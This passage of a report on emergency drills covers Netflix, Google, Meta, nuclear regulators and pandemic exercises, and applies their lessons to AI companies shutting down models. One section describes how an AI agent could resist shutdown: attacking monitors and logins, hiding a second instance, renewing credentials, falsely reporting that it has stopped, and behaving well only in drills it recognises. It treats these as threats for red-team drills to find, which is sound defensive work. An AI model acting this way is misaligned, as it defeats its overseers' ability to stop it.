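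In one experiment, Netflix delayed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds. Waiting requests filled all the available slots, so the system began sending new ones to a fallback. The time limit on each request was too long, so Netflix shortened it.

A successful experiment could still be misleading. Netflix had made one service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, the same service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them, a failure the experiment had not simulated. An AI company could make the same mistake if it practised withdrawing a model that was still answering normally, and then had to withdraw one that was already overloaded.

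*Chaos Engineering*, an O'Reilly book by Netflix engineers, reports that failures in Netflix's experiments sometimes spread beyond the chosen users and forced an emergency stop. It recommends a "big red button" for ending an experiment, preferably backed by software that can end it automatically.

### Google: stopping people as well as machines

Google's yearly Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Over several days, staff break live systems and forbid key people, including experts and managers, from helping. That restriction makes DiRT especially useful for an AI company, whose plan may depend on a few engineers who understand how the model runs.

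*Weathering the Unexpected*, an account by the programme's head, describes how Google limits the damage from its tests. Specialists from different teams review each test, which must have a plan for reversing it. Staff may first try a new test on an isolated copy of the system. During the tests, staff in a command centre watch for any that go wrong and reverse them. If a service's owners already know that it would fail a test, Google records a failure without running the test, because they would learn nothing from it. Google still tests services whose owners are sure they would pass.

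In one drill, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View by taking down a data centre in the area and disconnecting the headquarters. The disconnection stopped some teams from moving their work from the data centre to their office computers as planned. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their computers. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the emergency alerts, but redirecting the alerts depended on a system that was down.

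Even the telephone plan needed several attempts. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers discovered that the line held only 40 callers. A tabletop exercise could have shown that few people knew about the plan, but people tend to discover a capacity limit like this one by dialling in.

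DiRT occupies hundreds of staff for several days, and it has caused accidental outages and some loss of revenue. Its drills also don't cover everything that can go wrong. After Hurricane Sandy, the programme's head, Krishnan, told Network Computing that the storm had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

### Facebook's storm drills

Facebook, now called Meta, takes a service, a data centre or an entire region offline in what it calls storm drills. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that Jay Parikh, a Facebook executive, first used the name Project Storm in public in August 2016. In the early drills, emptying a region of traffic was quick but getting it to work as before was "actually much harder", Parikh said, according to AIwire (2016). Facebook had to invest in ways to make the restart predictable, including a tool that lists everything staff have to do.

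Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which staff cut the power to a region without preparing its systems. They wait about as long as a real response would take before isolating the region from the systems that assign work worldwide. A region is 50 to 60 times the size of the units whose failure Meta had previously tested, so engineers first practised on regions that had not yet opened and on copies of live ones. They then moved on to the newest and smallest live regions, and finally cut power to large ones that held storage and AI workloads.

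Meta decided beforehand that it would accept brief errors and a limited number of failed server racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to buildings or lasting trouble outside the region. These limits matter more here than at Netflix, where an engineer can stop an experiment on 1 per cent of users in seconds. Meta can't undo a power cut to a region, so it has to be fairly sure of the result before it starts.

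The most instructive fault was in the software that manages shutdowns. When power fails, Meta sends programs a signal to close. The signal also reached the programs managing the shutdown, which closed before they had finished and left other programs running with nothing to stop them. Meta now lets the managing programs ignore that signal. An AI company could easily build the same fault into its own plan, for instance by revoking every credential in a cluster, including the one its engineers need to check that the model has stopped.

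Meta's power-cut drills have mostly tested storage and databases. The company is only now extending them to regions serving live user traffic.

### The outage of 4 October 2021

The most severe known test of Facebook's drills was an accident. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to check the available capacity of the backbone, the private network that joins the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing program should have blocked it, but the program had a bug. Facebook (2021) published this explanation the next day. Johnny Young, a former IBM security expert, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming for so much to depend on one auditing tool.

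A safety feature then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer the queries that turn a web name into a numerical address. A site that can't reach a data centre stops advertising itself to the internet, which is sensible when the fault lies with that site. Because the backbone was down, all the sites stopped advertising themselves at once, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though the servers were still running.

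The engineers couldn't connect to the data centres either, because both their normal connection and their separate emergency network were down. Many of their repair tools also relied on the missing addresses. The company sent people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) puts the outage at about six hours.

Facebook credited earlier drills with helping it restore services once the backbone was back. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practised bringing services back in storm drills, and they increased the load gradually without further systemwide failures. Facebook's claim can't be tested, but it is plausible because the task closely resembled what staff had rehearsed.

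Facebook's engineers had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone. A drill that shuts down one region still leaves them with a network, working tools and other regions to fall back on. Years of these drills could make Facebook good at restarting without revealing that its engineers might be unable to reach the machines they needed to restart.

### A staged drill for an AI company

An AI company could work up to a live drill in the same way, for example to test whether it can withdraw its main model and move customers to an older one. The numbers in this plan are starting points, which the company should adjust once it knows how much its error rates vary on an ordinary day.

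| Stage | What staff do | What they measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper walk-through | Go through the plan line by line with everyone who has a part in it, including cloud partners. | Steps that lack a named person, a working login or an exact command; systems that several steps depend on | Go no further while any step has a gap. |
| Copy of the system | Shut down and restart a copy that handles artificial requests. | Minutes from the order to the last answer; programs still running afterwards | A command reaches anything outside the copy. |
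| One small cluster | Withdraw the model from a few live servers and let others take over their requests. | The same times, plus delays on the other servers | Failed requests stay one percentage point above normal for two minutes. |
| Fallback model | Move 1 per cent of users to the older model and compare them with another 1 per cent. | Requests answered and tasks completed in each group | 5 per cent of requests fail, or completed tasks fall three points below the comparison group. |
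| Timed restart | Shut down the small cluster completely, restart it, and return its users in steps of 10, 50 and 100 per cent. | Minutes from the restart order to the first correct answer and to full service | A safety filter is missing, the model is the wrong version, or errors rise after a step. |

The 5 per cent limit is the Netflix engineers' own example of a firm threshold. Counting failed requests isn't enough for an AI model, because the older model may answer every request but produce code that doesn't run or a form that the customer's software can't read. The company therefore also needs a few automated tasks with known correct results to send through both models. It should leave hospitals and emergency services out of the drill until they have tested the older model themselves, and count them as having failed, as Google does with services that aren't ready.

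Moving 1 per cent of users to the older model won't by itself show whether it could handle everyone. Suppose the main model handles 10,000 requests a second, while the older one handles 3,000 and has capacity for 6,000. Moving 1 per cent of the main model's users would raise the older model's load by only 100 requests a second, to 3,100. Moving all of them would raise it to 13,000, more than twice its capacity.

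One way round this, described in the Netflix engineers' book, is to send all the affected users to a few chosen servers. The AI company could set aside 1 per cent of the older model's servers, able to handle 60 requests a second, and send them 1 per cent of the older model's usual traffic, or 30 requests a second, plus the 100 displaced ones. Those servers would overload just as the full system would, while 99 per cent of users noticed nothing. The company could then add capacity or decide which customers to serve first. It could also time how long it takes to load the older model onto the chips the main model had been using, since waiting for capacity was the slowest part of Netflix's evacuations. But this small test can't overload the login and billing systems that all users share.

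Staff can abort the withdrawal by putting the model back, but if something goes wrong during the restart, they should leave users on the older model. The restart therefore shouldn't begin until the older model has been stable for a while. The drill measures only the technical part of restoring service, which took Anthropic about a day after the June suspension. Getting permission took more than two weeks.

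A command centre separate from the team under test should be able to end the drill. Its undo command should work only on the servers in the drill and expire when the drill ends. Otherwise, an attacker or an impatient manager could use it to quickly reverse a real shutdown.

Live stages should take place during office hours, as at Netflix, to protect customers. This makes them a poor test of whether anyone answers the phone at night, so the company still needs unannounced functional exercises at night and on weekends.

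### What the separate results add up to

Suppose that each of the six steps in an emergency plan (detect, assess, decide, act, notify and restore) works 95 per cent of the time, and that a failure in one step makes failure in another no more or less likely. The chance that all six work is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, so the plan would fail roughly one time in four. For the whole plan to work 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.1 per cent of the time.

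Staff need many trials to show that even one step is reliable. If a step fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at 59 trials. So after 59 trials without a failure, staff can say with 95 per cent confidence that the step fails less than 5 per cent of the time. If one trial fails, they need 93 in total to say the same.

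When staff test each of the six steps 59 times and never see a failure, the evidence for the whole plan is stronger than one might infer from the 74 per cent figure. Provided the steps are independent, the plan's success rate is the product of the steps' success rates, and the chance of seeing no failures is that product raised to the power of 59. If the plan worked 95 per cent of the time or less, that chance would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent again. So 59 clean trials of each step are as strong evidence about the plan as 59 clean runs from start to finish.

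Few companies will manage 59 drills for every step. Revoking a test agent's credentials 59 times, once each working day, would take about 12 weeks. Monthly drills, like Netflix's region evacuations, would take almost five years, and by then the company would have replaced the model and much of the software around it. The Netflix engineers' book warns that confidence in a result from any live system "decays with time". Human steps are even harder to drill this often, because a security chief who gets 59 practice calls at four in the morning will learn to expect them and may stop answering.

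### Shared causes of failure

The steps in a real plan are rarely independent. Several may need the same login system, network or person, and if that fails, they all fail. Treating the six steps as independent can therefore make the plan look less reliable than it is. If every failure comes from the same faulty login system, the steps either all work or all fail, and the plan works 95 per cent of the time instead of 74.

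Assuming that backups fail independently can make a company underestimate its risk. Suppose it has two ways to stop a model, each of which fails 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both methods fail together once in 400 attempts. But if both rely on a login system that is down 2 per cent of the time, and their other failures are unrelated, they fail together about once in 48 attempts. That is about eight times as often as the company expects, and testing the two methods on different days might not reveal the problem.

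Worse, the emergency itself may break the shared system. Staff usually test each step while everything else is working, so a perfect record shows only that each step works under normal conditions. Facebook's emergency network and its repair tools could each have passed a test in September 2021, but the same fault caused both to fail on 4 October. In Google's earthquake drill, everyone who could approve urgent requests or name replacement approvers was in Mountain View.

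The paper walk-through should therefore produce a list of everything that two or more steps depend on. In a later stage, staff can remove one item on the list, for example by running the shutdown on the copy while its login system is off. Google did something similar when it disconnected its headquarters. Removing items deliberately takes far fewer trials to find a shared weakness than waiting for one to turn up by chance.

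### Systems that resist or recognise a drill

An AI model working against its operators could be the most serious shared cause of failure. Unlike a power cut, an agent with administrator rights could deliberately target the monitoring tool, the staff's logins and the shutdown command in turn. The agents in the OpenAI incident gained such rights over one internal service. Drills with a passive model can't show how well a plan would work against agents that used those rights to stay running.

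A company can test some forms of resistance to shutdown by having people play the part of the model. On the copy of the system, one team could try to keep a single instance of the model running while another tries to shut everything down. The first team might start a hidden second instance, create new credentials before the old ones expire, or send the monitors a false report that the model has stopped. The drill should end if anything leaves the copy. The drill would find weaknesses, and the company could repeat it after each repair, but it would test only the tricks the first team thinks of.

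Another problem is that a model able to tell drills from emergencies could cooperate in every drill and resist only when the shutdown is real. The 59 clean trials would then show only how it behaves in drills. A capable agent could identify a drill because it takes place in office hours, involves 1 per cent of users, or appears in a shared calendar that the agent can read. Staff can keep the plan off systems the model can access and run drills at random times. They can also use the real shutdown command for routine maintenance, so that stopping a model becomes ordinary, just as Chaos Monkey made losing a server ordinary. Even so, if a model has just copied its weights to an outside machine, that is good evidence that the next shutdown is real.

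The most reliable results will come from controls the model can't reach. If staff can cut the small cluster's power with a switch that isn't connected to any network, they can time how long the cluster takes to shut down. That time shouldn't depend on whether the model detected the drill.

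## Nuclear plant exercises that test an evacuation plan without an evacuation

US nuclear plants, like AI companies, cannot fully test their emergency plans without doing harm. Evacuating the towns around a reactor every two years would cause road accidents and endanger hospital patients. Regulators have instead tested evacuation plans one part at a time for more than four decades, and score some of the results.

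### Who judges the plans

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed reactors without requiring an emergency plan for the surrounding area, according to *Emergency Preparedness* from GAO, Congress's audit office. That December, President Carter put FEMA in charge of coordinating those plans.

New rules in 1980 required a yearly exercise of the emergency plans for inside and outside the plant. The NRC later reduced this to once every two years, for state and local governments in 1984 and for the plants' own plans in 1996 (NRC, 2005).

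Under FEMA and NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, renewed in June 2025, FEMA judges whether the plans outside the plant are adequate and whether local authorities can carry them out. The NRC judges the plant, reviews FEMA's findings and decides whether the reactor may run. Before each evaluated exercise, the agencies agree with the plant and the local authorities on the "extent of play", which specifies the actions people will perform and those they will simulate.

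Some of the findings are public. FEMA scheduled a meeting in Lancaster to present preliminary results from a spring 2026 exercise in Pennsylvania and Maryland and to take comments, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2026).

### Testing an evacuation when nobody leaves

The plant's operators can practise in a simulator, a full-size copy of their control room driven by a computer model of the reactor. An instructor simulates a pump failure, and the operators use their instruments to decide which of four official classes the emergency falls into, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". Staff then fill in a notification form and phone the state or county while evaluators time them.

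Outside the plant, only a few of the crews needed for a real evacuation take part in the exercise. A bus driver might drive a school's evacuation route without children aboard, and a police officer might go to a junction and explain how she would direct traffic. These demonstrations can reveal that the driver has the wrong map, but not what would happen if 20,000 cars reached the junction.

Planners use a traffic model for that. They estimate how many cars will leave, when they will set off and how many each road can carry. In a much simplified example, 20,000 cars leave on two roads that each carry 1,500 cars an hour, so clearing the area takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If a crash closes one road at the start, it takes twice as long. If both roads stay open but another 5,000 cars leave from places that weren't told to evacuate, it takes 8 hours and 20 minutes.

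Planners can measure a road's capacity on any busy day, but no exercise shows how many frightened people would ignore instructions. Both affect the estimated evacuation time, which officials use to choose between evacuating people and telling them to stay indoors. If the estimate is wrong, staff could follow the plan perfectly and still leave people stuck in traffic under a radioactive cloud.

### How the scoring works

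The NRC scores three kinds of decision. The definitions below come from a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association (NEI, 2013). Plants used that edition until a revised one replaced it at the end of 2024, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*.

| Decision | On time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the emergency | Within 15 minutes of the instruments reaching a level listed in the plan | The class is the one the plan prescribes. |
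| Notify state or local authorities | First contact within 15 minutes of the classification or recommendation | The form gives the right class, wind direction, affected areas and other details. |
| Recommend how to protect the public | Within 15 minutes of the data becoming available | The advice, such as evacuation, is what the plan prescribes. |

A plant's score is the percentage of these decisions that its staff made correctly and on time over the past two years, in drills, exercises and real emergencies. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains the thresholds. At 90 per cent or above, the plant corrects its own mistakes under routine inspection. Below 90 per cent the NRC increases its oversight, and below 70 per cent it gets involved in the corrections.

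Simulator training can count too. NEI's guideline lets an evaluator play the county official and lets the employee who would make the call demonstrate it later. This is convenient, but the employee then demonstrates the call without the rush of preparing it.

Plants grade most of their own drills, so the rules try to prevent cheating. A plant must identify in advance which drills will count, and it can't remove a bad result afterwards. A separate indicator tracks whether at least 80 per cent of key emergency staff have taken part in the past two years. The NRC points out that without this indicator, a plant could coach one team through "dress rehearsals" and assess only that team.

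Suppose a plant with one reactor makes 60 scored decisions a year, roughly the number NRC staff expected. These are 25 classifications, 25 notifications of those classifications, five recommendations and five notifications of the recommendations. If the plant makes 12 mistakes in 120 decisions over two years, it scores exactly 90 per cent and stays in the top band, but a thirteenth mistake would lower its score to 89.2 per cent. The plant could then hold two extra drills with eight decisions each. If its staff got all 16 right, the score would rise to 123 out of 136, or 90.4 per cent. The NRC considered limiting how many decisions could count, but concluded that encouraging more practice was an advantage.

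Combining the decisions in one score is harder to defend. The same plant could get all ten of its recommendations wrong over two years and still score 91.7 per cent if it got everything else right, including the forms that passed on those recommendations. Inspectors would presumably notice the errors. NRC staff had considered three separate scores but concluded that there were too few decisions to support them.

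The 90 per cent threshold also has a weak basis. NRC staff looked at exercise reports from 1994 to 1997 and estimated that they covered 1,410 decisions, of which 51 were failures, a success rate of 96 per cent. They counted a decision as successful if inspectors hadn't reported a problem. They took the square root of the average success rate as its standard deviation, which gave 9.7 percentage points. They subtracted that from the average and rounded the result up to 90. The NRC concedes that this "may not be a mathematically rigorous use of the standard deviation".

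A plant scoring 90 per cent would be almost four standard deviations below average, assuming 120 independent decisions, each with a 96.4 per cent chance of success. The standard deviation of the score would be √(0.964 × 0.036 / 120), or about 1.7 percentage points. Mistakes probably cluster in bad drills, which would widen the normal range, but the 90 per cent threshold still looks generous. If failures are independent, a plant that gets each of the four steps in the example right 90 per cent of the time would get all four right only 66 per cent of the time.

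### What happens after a failure

FEMA distinguishes between people who performed badly and a plan that was inadequate. The distinction is useful because more training won't help staff who correctly followed a bad plan. Either kind of fault goes into an improvement plan, and FEMA's rules may require a state to hold a remedial exercise to show that it has corrected a weakness.

In the worst case, FEMA withdraws its approval of the emergency plans for the area outside the plant. If the NRC then finds no reasonable assurance that the authorities can protect the public, it gives the plant's owner 120 days' notice. If the problems remain after that, the NRC decides whether to shut the reactor down or take other action.

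Drill scores haven't recently brought any plant close to this. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that every indicator outside the top band from 2015 to 2024 concerned disturbances in reactor operation, so no plant fell below 90 per cent for drills in those ten years. The scores alone don't show whether plants have become very good at handling emergencies or very good at passing this test.

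The NRC has responded by checking less often. In March 2026 its commissioners approved King's proposals (Herrera 2026, in *Staff Requirements*), which include inspecting drills every two years instead of annually. By 2028 plants will also run the mock attacks that the NRC now leads, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Both changes save money, but they give outsiders fewer chances to notice if plants are grading themselves too leniently.

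### Shoreham: an exercise without the county

The Long Island Lighting Company built the Shoreham plant in Suffolk County, New York, and needed an emergency exercise before it could get a full licence. The county strongly opposed the plant and refused to take part, as a White House lawyer explained in a memo three weeks beforehand (Roberts (1986), in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*). It also passed a law with criminal penalties to stop the exercise. FEMA held the exercise without the county on 13 February 1986.

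Afterwards, FEMA declined to say whether the plan was adequate. GAO reports that FEMA thought it couldn't judge unless state and local governments took part or the company gained the legal authority to carry out the whole plan. A power company's staff may have no right to close a road, even if they are trained to direct traffic.

An NRC licensing board then decided that the exercise had revealed "fundamental flaws" in the plan. The arguments also covered whether there were enough school bus drivers and how long evacuating hospitals would take. The board was still dealing with these issues in the NRC's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning*. Meanwhile, the NRC proposed separate criteria for judging plans when a state or local government refuses to take part.

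In 1989 the company agreed to sell the plant to New York State for a dollar. The NRC granted the licence a few weeks later, but the state gave up the licence and dismantled the plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, the company had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on the plant.

Neither way of treating the county's refusal is satisfactory. If a plan fails whenever a local government stays away, every local government has a veto. If the regulator assumes that the county's police would help in a real accident, it is probably right, but the police would not have practised. An AI company has a similar problem if its shutdown plan needs a cloud provider or a foreign government to switch off copies of a model. The company should count that part of the plan as untested until the provider or government has joined an exercise.

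### Indian Point: compliance or protection?

The Indian Point nuclear plant was 35 miles north of New York City. About 300,000 people lived within ten miles of it, more than around any other US nuclear plant, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly. After the September 2001 attacks, many residents worried about terrorism. Governor George Pataki hired James Lee Witt, a former FEMA director, to review the emergency plans.

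The draft of James Lee Witt Associates' *Review of Emergency Preparedness of Areas Adjacent to Indian Point and Millstone* came out in January 2003. Witt criticized the plans and exercises for focusing more on complying with regulations than on protecting people from radiation. According to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear Plants Slammed for No Terror Planning*, he also thought the plans ignored the risk of a terrorist attack, but he did not call for the plant to close.

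The NRC (2003) first responded six days after the draft was published, pointing out that its rules require plants to prepare comprehensive plans and exercise them periodically, to assure that people can and will act to protect the public. This doesn't really answer Witt, who knew that plants held exercises but doubted that they tested the right things. The NRC also concluded that the draft gave "undue weight" to a terrorist attack, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2003). FEMA disagreed with some of Witt's points but thought several were worth considering at Indian Point and nationwide. Indian Point kept running until 2021.

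The NRC had a reasonable point about terrorism, since a bus driver follows the same route whatever caused the accident. But if an attack released radiation within two hours, an evacuation that takes almost seven hours would leave many people on the road, even if officials had met every 15-minute deadline.

Witt's broader criticism also applies to the scoring. A decision counts as correct if it matches the plan, so the score measures how well staff follow the plan, not whether the plan would protect people. Testing that requires challenging the plan's assumptions, for example by running the traffic model with twice as many people ignoring instructions.

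### What AI companies could copy

Scoring decisions is the nuclear practice that would transfer most easily to AI companies. A company could score how its staff classify an incident, whom they notify and whether they pause the model, with a time limit for each. It should score the pause separately, so that correctly completed forms can't hide a failure to stop a dangerous model. It also needs far more practice than a nuclear plant gets, because a plant making five recommendations a year would take almost 12 years to reach the benchmark of 59 clean trials.

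Independent evaluators are useful even if they attend only some of the drills. The company could mark every drill, and an outside evaluator could mark a random sample without seeing the company's marks. If the company gives itself 96 per cent on the sampled drills and the evaluator gives it 80, the company's marks for the other drills are probably too generous as well.

Nuclear exercises are a less useful model for surprise drills, because the NRC publishes their schedule. However, the NRC (2026) normally doesn't let players wait at their posts before an exercise begins, so evaluators can see how long players take to get there. An AI company could go further by telling staff the month of an exercise but not the day or hour.

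AI companies lack a common set of emergency classes based on measurements. A nuclear operator can compare an instrument reading with a level in the plan, but the published AI severity scales differ from one another and rely on judgment, so two graders could easily disagree about the correct class. A company could start with events it can detect, such as an agent gaining administrator rights outside its assigned systems, and write down the class for each.

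AI incidents also have no faithful simulator. A nuclear plant's simulator copies a particular control room, and the physics of the reactor is well understood. Replayed logs of an AI incident don't change when responders revoke a password. Responders can instead practice on a live model in an isolated environment, but it may not behave as it would outside, or as its successor will.

The NRC can require nuclear plants to hold emergency exercises, judge those exercises and close a plant whose emergency plan is inadequate. No US regulator has comparable authority over AI. Congress could create that authority, but it shouldn't copy the two-year scoring period, because AI companies replace their models so often that much of a two-year score would come from models they no longer run. With ten short simulated alerts a week, a company could collect as many scored decisions in three months as the nuclear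 plant in the example does in two years.

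## Pandemic exercises and what governments did with their findings

Britain and the United States both held large pandemic exercises in the few years before Covid-19, which gives emergency planners a rare chance to compare rehearsals with a real emergency. The exercises exposed many of the problems that appeared in 2020, but the two governments had fixed few of them by then.

### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

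For three days in October 2016, more than 950 people in Britain worked through an imaginary influenza pandemic called swan flu. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums. These forums are local partnerships of public services that plan for disasters. Most participants stayed at their usual workplaces, phoned and emailed each other, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In the terms used for AI plans, this was a functional exercise.

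The scenario began in the seventh week of the response, before the vaccine had arrived. The pandemic would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) found the command structure sound, but called the country's plans and capability "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It lists 22 lessons. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Local responders used at least three sets of planning figures, all derived from the same data. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but nobody could work out how many places were available because private companies ran much of the sector.

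### Crimson Contagion, 2019

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar earlier that year. In the scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus home from China, and doctors detect the first US cases in Chicago. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organisations.

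According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department was supposed to lead the federal response but couldn't assign tasks to other departments or pay for their help. Participants weren't sure whether HHS or FEMA was in charge, and both agencies sent briefings to the White House. The country couldn't make enough vaccines, masks or syringes, and HHS expected to need more than $10 billion immediately to secure supplies. Staff who tried to work from home faced a shortage of laptops and limits on the number of remote connections.

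According to one heading in the report, the exercise let states "test and validate" their plans. The text under that heading describes gaps that the states found and planned to fix, and finding gaps does not validate a plan.

### What happened in 2020

Many of the American problems came back within months. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reports on interviews with officials from ten states and six FEMA regions. Officials in eight of the states and five of the regions described poor coordination between emergency managers and public health agencies early in the pandemic, particularly over supplies. All ten states had trouble getting or sharing information. When the first flight evacuating Americans from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, it was unclear which agency was in charge. Crimson Contagion had revealed the same kind of confusion, though the exercise hadn't included an evacuation.

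HHS officials told GAO that they hadn't been able to address the findings because they were busy with the pandemic, and FEMA officials said much the same. This is a fair excuse for an exercise held only five months before the pandemic began, but not for the older warnings. GAO reviewed 19 reports on exercises and real incidents from 2009 to 2019 and found 155 problems involving more than one federal department. About two-thirds of them concerned coordination or information.

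Britain had more than three years to act on Cygnus. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, including work on social care. Officials also had to build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch during the pandemic. Cygnus had not tested either one, though earlier exercises had raised both.

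### Why the lessons stayed open

After Cygnus, a committee of ministers met in February 2017 and asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the follow-up work. The committee never met again. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but ministers extended its work into 2019. It held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019.

Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even if Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, had not taken staff away from pandemic work. An official had already warned in August 2017 that the programme lacked resources. Hallett accepts that Yellowhammer, the usual explanation for the missed deadline, did cause delays.

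The board may even have made matters worse by reassuring people. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had believed everything was in hand because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". A minister who asked how many lessons had been completed would have been less reassured.

In February 2016, officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. It produced 12 actions, but the Department of Health never assigned them to anyone. One was to write a briefing paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak. Nobody completed the paper, although writing it required no new laboratory or law.

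Other tasks depended on work that another body had to finish first. The Welsh board seems to have waited for the UK board to update the 2011 national influenza strategy, which Britain didn't replace until March 2026.

Governments kept the findings secret from people who could have used them. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus, and private care home companies and the Royal College of Nursing had no chance to learn from the results. The public first saw the report when someone leaked it to The Guardian in May 2020, according to BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020). HHS told readers of its own report to keep unattended copies in a locked container, and released the report in September 2020 after a freedom of information request.

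Publishing the reports might not have led to action, and Hallett lists secrecy only as a possible cause. AI companies that keep their findings secret for security reasons could still publish how many findings remain unresolved and how long they have been open.

### Rehearsing for the wrong disease

Completing all 22 lessons would still have prepared Britain mainly for influenza. Planners assumed that an influenza pandemic would spread whatever the government did, so Cygnus focused on coping with the sick and the dead. Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

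Exercise Alice involved a coronavirus, but its scenario stopped at 50 cases and about 650 contacts. The health department had therefore rehearsed a small outbreak of a new disease and a huge outbreak of a familiar one, but nobody asked how Britain might stop a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

Both Cygnus and Crimson Contagion also started about seven weeks into the simulated emergency. Seven weeks after Britain confirmed its first COVID-19 cases in 2020, it was days away from its first lockdown. An exercise that starts so late skips the period when officials are still arguing about how bad the disease is and whether they can contain it.

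British ministers noticed part of the problem. At their meeting in February 2017 they asked for plans covering different kinds of pandemic, and for work on more radical ways to slow transmission, such as encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home. The readiness board's work plan left out both requests, so poor follow-up was part of the reason the narrow scenario did damage.

More varied scenarios wouldn't have been enough either. Of the 71 American exercises from 2009 to 2019 whose scenarios GAO knew, only 22 involved natural influenza. The others included anthrax attacks, other human diseases, and diseases of animals and plants. Yet problems with coordination and information persisted throughout the decade, which GAO blames partly on agencies having no routine for comparing their results and looking for common causes.

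AI companies could easily make the same mistake. A company that had rehearsed only for a repeat of Anthropic's suspension in June 2026 would have been poorly prepared for the OpenAI incident a month later. A simple precaution is to repeat the exercise with one assumption changed, for instance that the model isn't public or that the alarm comes from another company.

### Did the exercises help at all?

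In an October 2020 answer reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament (2020), a minister said the British government had accepted all 22 Cygnus lessons and acted on each. Officials had drafted an influenza bill after the exercise, which the government quickly adapted for Covid-19. They had also done some work on managing large numbers of deaths. This is consistent with Hallett's figure of 14 incomplete lessons, since a department can act on a lesson for years without finishing it.

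In the United States, HHS and FEMA practised working from each other's operations centres during Crimson Contagion. They shared a centre again in 2020, which officials described to GAO as an example of better coordination. Federal agencies also adapted the plan they had used in the exercise. The March 2020 version included options for either HHS or FEMA to lead. Seven months earlier, participants in the exercise had been confused about which agency should do so.

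It's hard to say how much difference any of this made, because nobody can observe how Britain would have responded without Cygnus. Hallett, who had read thousands of documents, writes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its past exercises. That is a reasonable judgment, but she did not measure the effect.

Comparing countries doesn't settle the question. South Korea and Taiwan quickly traced and isolated early Covid-19 cases, but they had built their systems after real outbreaks of MERS and SARS. Governments may be more willing to spend money after a real outbreak than after an exercise. Both countries also differ from Britain in many other ways. Comparing the 12 states in Crimson Contagion with the other 38 wouldn't settle it either, because the participants had little time to change anything before the pandemic.

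It is much easier to measure whether the same findings recur. British exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly identified problems with testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls, and spare capacity in hospitals and social care. By this standard, the exercises were effective at finding problems but not at getting them fixed.

### Exercise Pegasus, 2025

Britain's next big exercise corrected several of these faults. Exercise Pegasus took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, with a day each for the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease, so participants had to deal with the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. The disease was an enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), so they couldn't simply follow the influenza plan. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

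Thousands of people from all four UK nations took part. In January, a minister told the House of Lords that the government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). AI companies should also rehearse recovery, given Anthropic's long wait to restore its models.

The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, draws on early findings from Pegasus. Officials plan to build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and to enlarge stockpiles of testing chemicals and equipment. But even before Pegasus, the inquiry had called for better testing and tracing, so it isn't clear how much the exercise added.

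The government promised a full report for winter 2026. Hallett had recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Counting from the last live day in October 2025, the report would have been due in January 2026. Even counting from the end of a recovery phase in August, a winter report would be slightly late.

Pegasus also used only one disease. Merron (2025), the health minister, told the Lords in *Pandemic Preparedness* that the lessons will apply to a range of diseases and routes of transmission. That may be true, and repeating part of the exercise with a different disease would test it.

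### An owner, a date and a retest

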